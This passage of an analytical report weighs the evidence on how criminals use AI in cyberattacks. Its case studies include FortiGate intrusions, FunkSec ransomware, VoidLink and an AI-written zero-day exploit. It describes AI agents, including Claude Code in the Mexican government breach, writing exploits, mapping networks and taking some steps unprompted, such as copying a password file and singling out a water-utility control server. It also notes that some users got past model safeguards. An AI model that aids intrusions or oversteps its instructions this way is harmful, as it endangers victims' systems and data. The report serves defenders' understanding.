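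AI made more difference in spam websites, social media bots and romance scams. These schemes earn very little per attempt and were already heavily automated, so cheap text and pictures were immediately useful. People still had to do a lot of editing and supervision, and many complained that competition was driving down their income. Hughes and colleagues wrote that routine work of this kind, including writing convincing phishing emails, was a far larger part of AI use than hacking. That fits the phishing experiments, although Hughes and colleagues admitted that the forums they studied gave little direct insight into professional fraud.

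The researchers' original sample ended just before coding agents became popular, so they extended it to 10 July 2026, bringing the total to 175,290 threads, and read 575 for the update. From January, forum members adopted Claude for programming in large numbers, much as legitimate companies did. They mostly used it to write the ordinary software that an illegal business needs, not attack tools. Beginners complained that they still couldn't get anything useful from it. Other members announced programs they had finished with AI's help, then complained that they couldn't make money from them. The agents people discussed mostly did administrative chores and ran bots. The researchers concluded that only people who already had skills were using AI coding effectively.

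This conclusion is hard to reconcile with RAND's retest, in which skill hardly seemed to matter. The kind of work may partly explain the difference. A hacking challenge ends when the agent finds the answer, but someone has to keep a criminal business's software working. Forum members had begun to complain much more about AI-written code that was difficult to maintain. Another possible explanation is that few beginners had tried using an agent for an attack.

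Public forums are a fairly good source of evidence about beginners, because people who are stuck ask for help there. They are a worse source on beginners who succeed, since someone whose AI agent does everything has no reason to post. Hughes and colleagues replied that if AI were turning novices into capable attackers, people would be selling guides and services based on it, and they found hardly any. Skilled groups that work in private are a separate problem, because their activity may not show up on public forums.

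Evidence from the forums also partly supported Hutchins's prediction that filters would keep unskilled people from using AI maliciously. The researchers concluded that safeguards had made commercial models noticeably harder for beginners to misuse, although some people got past the safeguards.

### The FortiGate break-ins

At least one attacker of modest skill used AI on a large scale. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking individual or small group broke into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. These firewalls control the traffic between an organisation's network and the internet. CJ Moses, security chief of Amazon's integrated security division, described the campaign in AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026).

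The attacker searched for FortiGate administrator login pages that had been left open to the internet and tried common passwords. Some owners had used a weak or reused password with no second check, such as a code sent to a phone, so the attacker did not need to exploit any flaw in the software. The attacker found more passwords in the devices' configuration files and used them to enter the networks behind the devices. At several organisations, the attacker stole the complete database of user credentials. The attacker also targeted backup servers, which ransomware gangs often disable so that victims can't restore their files, but AWS did not report any ransomware.

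AWS rated the attacker's own ability as "low-to-medium" and said AI had added a great deal to it. The attacker could run standard hacking tools and automate routine jobs, but couldn't adapt when an attack failed. They used at least two commercial AI services to write the scripts and plan the attacks. In one case the attacker gave an AI service a full map of a victim's network, including working passwords, and asked how to reach more machines, a use the NCSC's directors had predicted in March 2023. AWS did not say whether the advice worked. In general, the attacker failed at almost anything beyond the simplest automated attacks and moved on when a network was well protected.

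Some accounts made the attacker sound less skilled or more successful than AWS did. TechCentral.ie's *AI helps novice threat actor compromise FortiGate devices in dozens of countries* (2026) called the attacker a "novice", a lower rating than AWS gave. A weekly bulletin from Shykevich's employer, Check Point Research (2026), said the attackers exploited two known flaws in the backup software Veeam, whereas AWS reported attempts and said the attacker's notes recorded repeated failures.

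The AWS case is much stronger evidence for the low-skill claim than the forum posts of 2022, because it involves real victims and AWS could read working files that the attacker had carelessly left on a public server. AWS thought that a campaign of this size would once have needed a much larger and more skilled team. This is an expert judgement rather than a measurement, and people were automating the guessing of common passwords across the internet long before ChatGPT. AWS also sells security products, and its article recommends several of them.

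The attacker already knew how to use hacking tools, so the case does not show that someone with "zero knowledge in code" could have done the same. It fits a narrower version of the claim, that AI lets a mediocre attacker reach many more poorly protected victims. It is also consistent with the forum study, because Hughes and colleagues accepted that a few widely reported cases had occurred and doubted only that they were typical.

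## Whether attacks have become more sophisticated

Shykevich said in late 2023 that AI would take malware to a new level, but he didn't describe that level. It could mean better engineered malware that hides well, works reliably and does more. It could also mean that attackers use AI to find unknown flaws and write exploits for them, or that an AI system carries out an attack itself, running the commands and deciding what to try next. Progress in one doesn't require progress in the others. For example, an AI agent can break into a poorly protected network with old techniques, and people can operate very advanced malware without AI.

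### FunkSec

The ransomware group FunkSec appeared in late 2024 and listed over 85 victims in just over a month. No other ransomware group listed as many that December. FunkSec stole and encrypted files, and sometimes demanded as little as $10,000. Check Point Research concluded in January 2025 that most of its members were inexperienced. One had asked on a forum what hackers do with leaked data.

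The victim count came from FunkSec's own website. Some of the data FunkSec published came from old leaks by hacktivists, people who hack for political causes. The listed victims included a travel booking company and a seller of household appliances, but The Record's *New amateurish ransomware group FunkSec using AI to develop malware* found no public confirmation from them. At least some of the attacks were probably real, because Zezula (2025) wrote in *Decrypted* that the antivirus company Avast had worked with law enforcement to help victims recover their files.

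The main sign that FunkSec used AI was its code comments, which were in perfect English although its members otherwise wrote very basic English. The group also said AI had helped with its ransomware, and released a chatbot for criminal use. This is reasonable evidence that AI was involved, but a person could have written some of the code and asked a model to add the comments.

FunkSec's ransomware was clearly more advanced than USDoD's broken script of 2022. It turned off Windows' built-in antivirus program, deleted Windows' backup copies and encrypted the victim's files. But it was badly organised. It ran the routine for disabling security twice in a row, and the code for encrypting folders appeared five times. The programs it shut down included Spotify and Notepad. Only three antivirus engines detected version 1.5 when someone first uploaded it to VirusTotal, which checks files with many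 antivirus products, though this may only mean that the file was new.

The author released some versions only days apart, which fits the speed claim, but nobody knows how fast he would have worked without AI. The gang lasted until mid-March 2025 and claimed 113 victims, according to The Record's *Decryptor released for FunkSec ransomware*. That July, Avast published a free decryption tool. FunkSec is fairly good evidence that AI can help a beginner produce working ransomware, but the ransomware wasn't sophisticated.

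### VoidLink

In December 2025 Check Point Research found much better malware called VoidLink, a framework for controlling Linux computers, especially cloud servers, after someone has broken into them. It has a program that runs on the victim's machine, a server that sends commands to that program, and a web page for the operators. The program can hide deep inside the operating system and change its behaviour when it detects security products. More than 30 plugins add functions such as collecting information and moving to other machines. The researchers first thought that a coordinated team had spent months on VoidLink.

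They changed their minds because the developer had left a folder on a server open to the internet. The folder contained source code, planning documents and files from TRAE SOLO, a coding agent made by the Chinese company ByteDance. TRAE had automatically saved parts of the developer's original instructions.

The developer started with an outline of the design and a small amount of code. TRAE turned these into a detailed plan for three teams, which seem to have existed only in the plan. The plan divided the work into sprints, short stages that each end with working, tested code. It also set rules for writing the code and specified tests that each part had to pass. The agent could then write one stage at a time while the developer checked the results, and if it broke something, the developer could go back to the last version that worked. A written plan with tests does much to solve the problem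 Hutchins raised, that ChatGPT loses track of a program's parts, but the developer still had to know enough to direct and check the work.

The earliest plan, dated 27 November 2025, covered 20 weeks, and the full schedule covered 30. But a test report from 4 December described a working program of more than 88,000 lines, or over 12,000 lines a day, far more than one person could write by hand. Check Point Research had also watched VoidLink gain features much faster than the schedule allowed. The planning documents had the uniform, very detailed style of AI-written text, and the source code followed the rules in those documents almost exactly. When the researchers gave the same documents to an ordinary version of TRAE, it produced code that resembled VoidLink in structure and content.

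The repeat experiment showed only that an agent could have written VoidLink from those plans. Human programmers might have followed the rules just as closely. But combined with the saved instructions and the pace of the work, the experiment is strong evidence that AI wrote most of the code. The evidence for how many people were involved is weaker. In January 2026 the researchers wrote that a single person had "likely" directed the work. By March, in Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026), they had dropped the "likely".

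The amount of time saved is also uncertain. The 30 weeks came from an AI-written schedule, and nobody measured how long human teams would have taken. Talos, the threat intelligence team at the networking company Cisco, found VoidLink victims from as early as September 2025, two months before the developer supposedly started. Talos thought these victims had version 1.0 and that the leaked plans were for version 2.0. If so, the developer spent that week on a new version of an existing program, even if the agent rewrote all the code. Talos put the development time at about two months and thought a small team would have struggled to match that without AI. This still supports the claim that AI speeds up malware development, but the saving may be much smaller than the difference between 30 weeks and one.

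VoidLink had no confirmed infections when Check Point Research first described it in January 2026. Talos then linked VoidLink to a group it calls UAT-9921, whose victims were mainly technology companies, with some in finance. The group got in with passwords it already had or through flaws in server software, and it didn't seem to use AI during the break-ins.

Nobody has established that VoidLink's author was a criminal. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Chinese-Made Malware Framework Targets Linux-Based Cloud Environments* reported that VoidLink might have been intended for criminals or for legitimate security testing, and that its documentation suggested a commercial product. VoidLink logs every action and has view-only accounts, both useful when managers or lawyers supervise an operation. Partly for this reason, Talos could not rule out that the break-ins were authorised tests of the victims'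 defences. The people using VoidLink had some of its source code, but Talos didn't know how closely they were connected to its developer.

VoidLink is far more advanced than the three forum programs of 2022. It's less clear whether it exceeds what a good developer could produce, which was Shykevich's standard. Professional teams were already building frameworks of this kind, and VoidLink's developer was clearly skilled. AI seems to have let one good developer, or a very small group, do the work of a team.

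### A zero-day exploit

On 11 May 2026, Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed attackers had developed with AI. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), well-known cybercriminals had planned together to use it against many targets at once. The exploit was a Python script to bypass two-factor authentication (the extra check after a password) in a popular open-source tool for managing computer systems through a web browser.

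The tool's developer had written an exception into the code that wrongly treated something as trusted. Automated testing tools mostly look for crashes and unsafe handling of input, and tend to miss this type of mistake because the program runs exactly as written. A language model can compare the exception with the rule the code is supposed to enforce and identify the contradiction.

The exploit was limited because an attacker still needed a valid username and password. But criminals trade stolen passwords, and two-factor authentication is meant to make those passwords useless. An exploit like this one could have extended a campaign like the FortiGate break-ins to accounts protected by two-factor authentication.

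Google was highly confident that an AI model had helped find the flaw and write the exploit. The script had textbook formatting, detailed help menus and many explanatory comments, one of which included a made-up score for the flaw on the standard scale for rating security flaws. These features are good evidence that AI wrote the script, but weak evidence about who found the flaw. A person could have found it and then asked a model for the code. Google argued that language models are particularly good at spotting such flaws, which makes discovery by AI plausible but does not prove it. Google did not identify the model, though Fortune (2026) reported that it was probably neither Google's Gemini nor Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

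There are no known victims. Google told the tool's maker about the flaw and said that finding the exploit early may have prevented its use. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that the criminals had also made errors that probably interfered with its use. John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, said there were probably many more AI-made zero-days for every one that investigators could trace. He may be right, but he gave no evidence for estimating the number.

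Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) describes a legitimate researcher who used an ordinary AI subscription to find a 13-year-old flaw in Apache ActiveMQ, a program that passes messages between other programs. He credited Claude with about 80% of the work. The digest also reports that criminals exploited a newly published flaw within 12 hours, before anyone had published example code. Check Point's researchers considered this speed consistent with the use of AI, but a skilled person might also write an exploit that quickly.

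### Attacks carried out by AI

Some malware now gets instructions from an AI model while it is running. PROMPTSPY, which spies on Android phones, sends Gemini a description of the screen and receives instructions on where to tap or swipe. Early reports said it used these instructions to stay in the phone's list of recent apps, but Google Threat Intelligence Group found that it was designed for other tasks too. PROMPTSPY can adapt to what is on the screen, but it depends on a model run by Google, which disabled the accounts and other resources behind the malware.

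AI did much more of the work in a series of break-ins at Mexican government bodies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026. Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, investigated them after recovering files from servers the attacker had used. Gambit had just announced $61 million in funding, according to Security Boulevard's *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI Chatbots to Breach Mexican Government Systems*, so the publicity came at a useful time. However, Schneier on Security's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government* reported that Anthropic also investigated, stopped the activity and banned the accounts.

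Gambit's account of what the attacker stole is more disputed. SC Media reported that the attacker took nearly 195 million taxpayer records, along with voter lists, civil registry files and government employees' login details, but Mexico's tax authority and electoral institute dismissed the reported breach.

One person broke into nine agencies, according to Check Point Research. Claude Code wrote exploits, mapped the networks and helped the attacker gain more control over the machines. The attacker sent data from the servers to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for analysis and used the results to give Claude new tasks. The recovered files recorded 1,088 instructions from the attacker and 5,317 commands run by the AI over 34 sessions, or about five commands per instruction, so the person stayed closely involved. Claude also did some things without being specifically asked, such as copying the encrypted password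 file from a civil registry server, although this was consistent with the attacker's general guidance.

Gambit asked Dragos, a company that protects industrial systems, to examine the attack on a water and drainage utility serving the Monterrey area. Dragos studied more than 350 files, most of them malicious scripts written by AI. Its paper *AI in the Breach* explains that the attacker got into the utility's office network and asked Claude to explore it. Claude found a server linking that network to the equipment that monitors and controls the water system. The attacker hadn't mentioned industrial equipment, but Claude identified the server as a valuable target. It read the manufacturer's documentation, made lists of likely passwords and tried them automatically. None of the passwords worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the control systems.

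Claude also wrote a 17,000-line program with 49 parts for jobs such as collecting passwords and moving between machines, and kept correcting it during the attack. A separate program for controlling the hacked machines went from a basic version to a professional one within two days. Dragos estimated that AI had reduced days or weeks of this kind of work to hours. But the program used publicly known techniques, and Dragos found nothing new in the methods. The attack is strong evidence for the speed claim, and it shows that an AI agent can do much of the work of a real intrusion, in addition to solving practice challenges like RAND's.

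The breach is weaker evidence that sophisticated criminals are making better use of AI. Nobody has identified the attacker. Check Point's researchers called the breach financially motivated, but it's hard to be sure of an unknown person's motive. Dragos said the attacker showed no meaningful knowledge of industrial systems, but didn't rate their general hacking skill.

Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026*, published in July 2026, cited the breach to support its claim that AI had "crossed from assistant to operator". "Operator" is fair if it means that AI typed the commands and fixed the tools, but misleading if it suggests that AI chose to attack Mexico or ran the campaign alone. Dragos was more cautious and said it had not seen attackers using autonomous AI to break into and disrupt industrial systems.

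Anthropic had reported a similar case in November 2025, in which hackers linked to China used Claude Code for espionage. Independent researchers disputed that report because Anthropic had not published any technical traces that others could use to look for the same attackers. The Mexican case is more convincing because Gambit recovered the attacker's files and Dragos could study some of them.

Criminals can also buy AI that does part of a fraud for them. EvilTokens, a phishing service, takes over email accounts and uses AI models to search up to 5,000 stolen messages for account numbers, payment deadlines and who reports to whom. The models then draft fraudulent emails in the victim's own style. Shykevich had predicted almost exactly this use of stolen correspondence in January 2023. The fraud is old, but it used to require someone to read the stolen messages. Buyers of EvilTokens don't need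 to know anything about AI. The security company Sekoia had exposed the service by April 2026, and its operators responded by announcing more AI features. The digest describing EvilTokens gives no figures for how much its customers have stolen.

### What investigators can see

The forum study by Hughes and colleagues found hardly any of this. A plausible explanation from Check Point Research is that more capable attackers, who plan the work and know what to ask for, leave far fewer traces on forums, so the study may have undercounted them. Most of the AI use Check Point sees on forums is unsophisticated, with people asking a model for malware as if it were a search engine.

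Investigators often can't tell from finished malware whether someone used AI to make it. FunkSec's comments and the made-up score in the zero-day script were lucky clues. VoidLink looked like the work of a human team until its developer exposed the files. Check Point Research wrote that every operation in its spring digest had come to light through an attacker's mistake or an AI company's monitoring, rather than the victim's own defences. Careful attackers may therefore be using AI in ways that nobody has noticed.

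Attackers may be using AI less than Check Point's researchers suspect. After VoidLink, the researchers recommended treating AI involvement as "a default working assumption", even when there was no sign of it. That assumption may be sensible for defenders, but it would be a poor way to count cases, because every piece of well-made malware would then seem to support the claim that AI has made attacks more sophisticated.

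Security companies also choose which cases to publish, and have reason to pick the most striking ones. VoidLink and the Mexican breach show what one person could do with AI by early 2026, but judging how common such cases are would require a count of ordinary attacks.

Companies that run AI models can see some activity that doesn't appear on forums, because attackers have to send them requests. Google Threat Intelligence Group, drawing partly on activity it saw on Gemini, found North Korean hackers sending thousands of prompts to analyse known flaws and test exploits for them. But it also wrote that attackers mostly used AI as everyone else did, for research and for fixing problems, which is close to what Hughes and colleagues found among skilled forum members. Google gave no figures for the different uses, and it can't see what attackers do with other companies' models or with models they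 run on their own computers.
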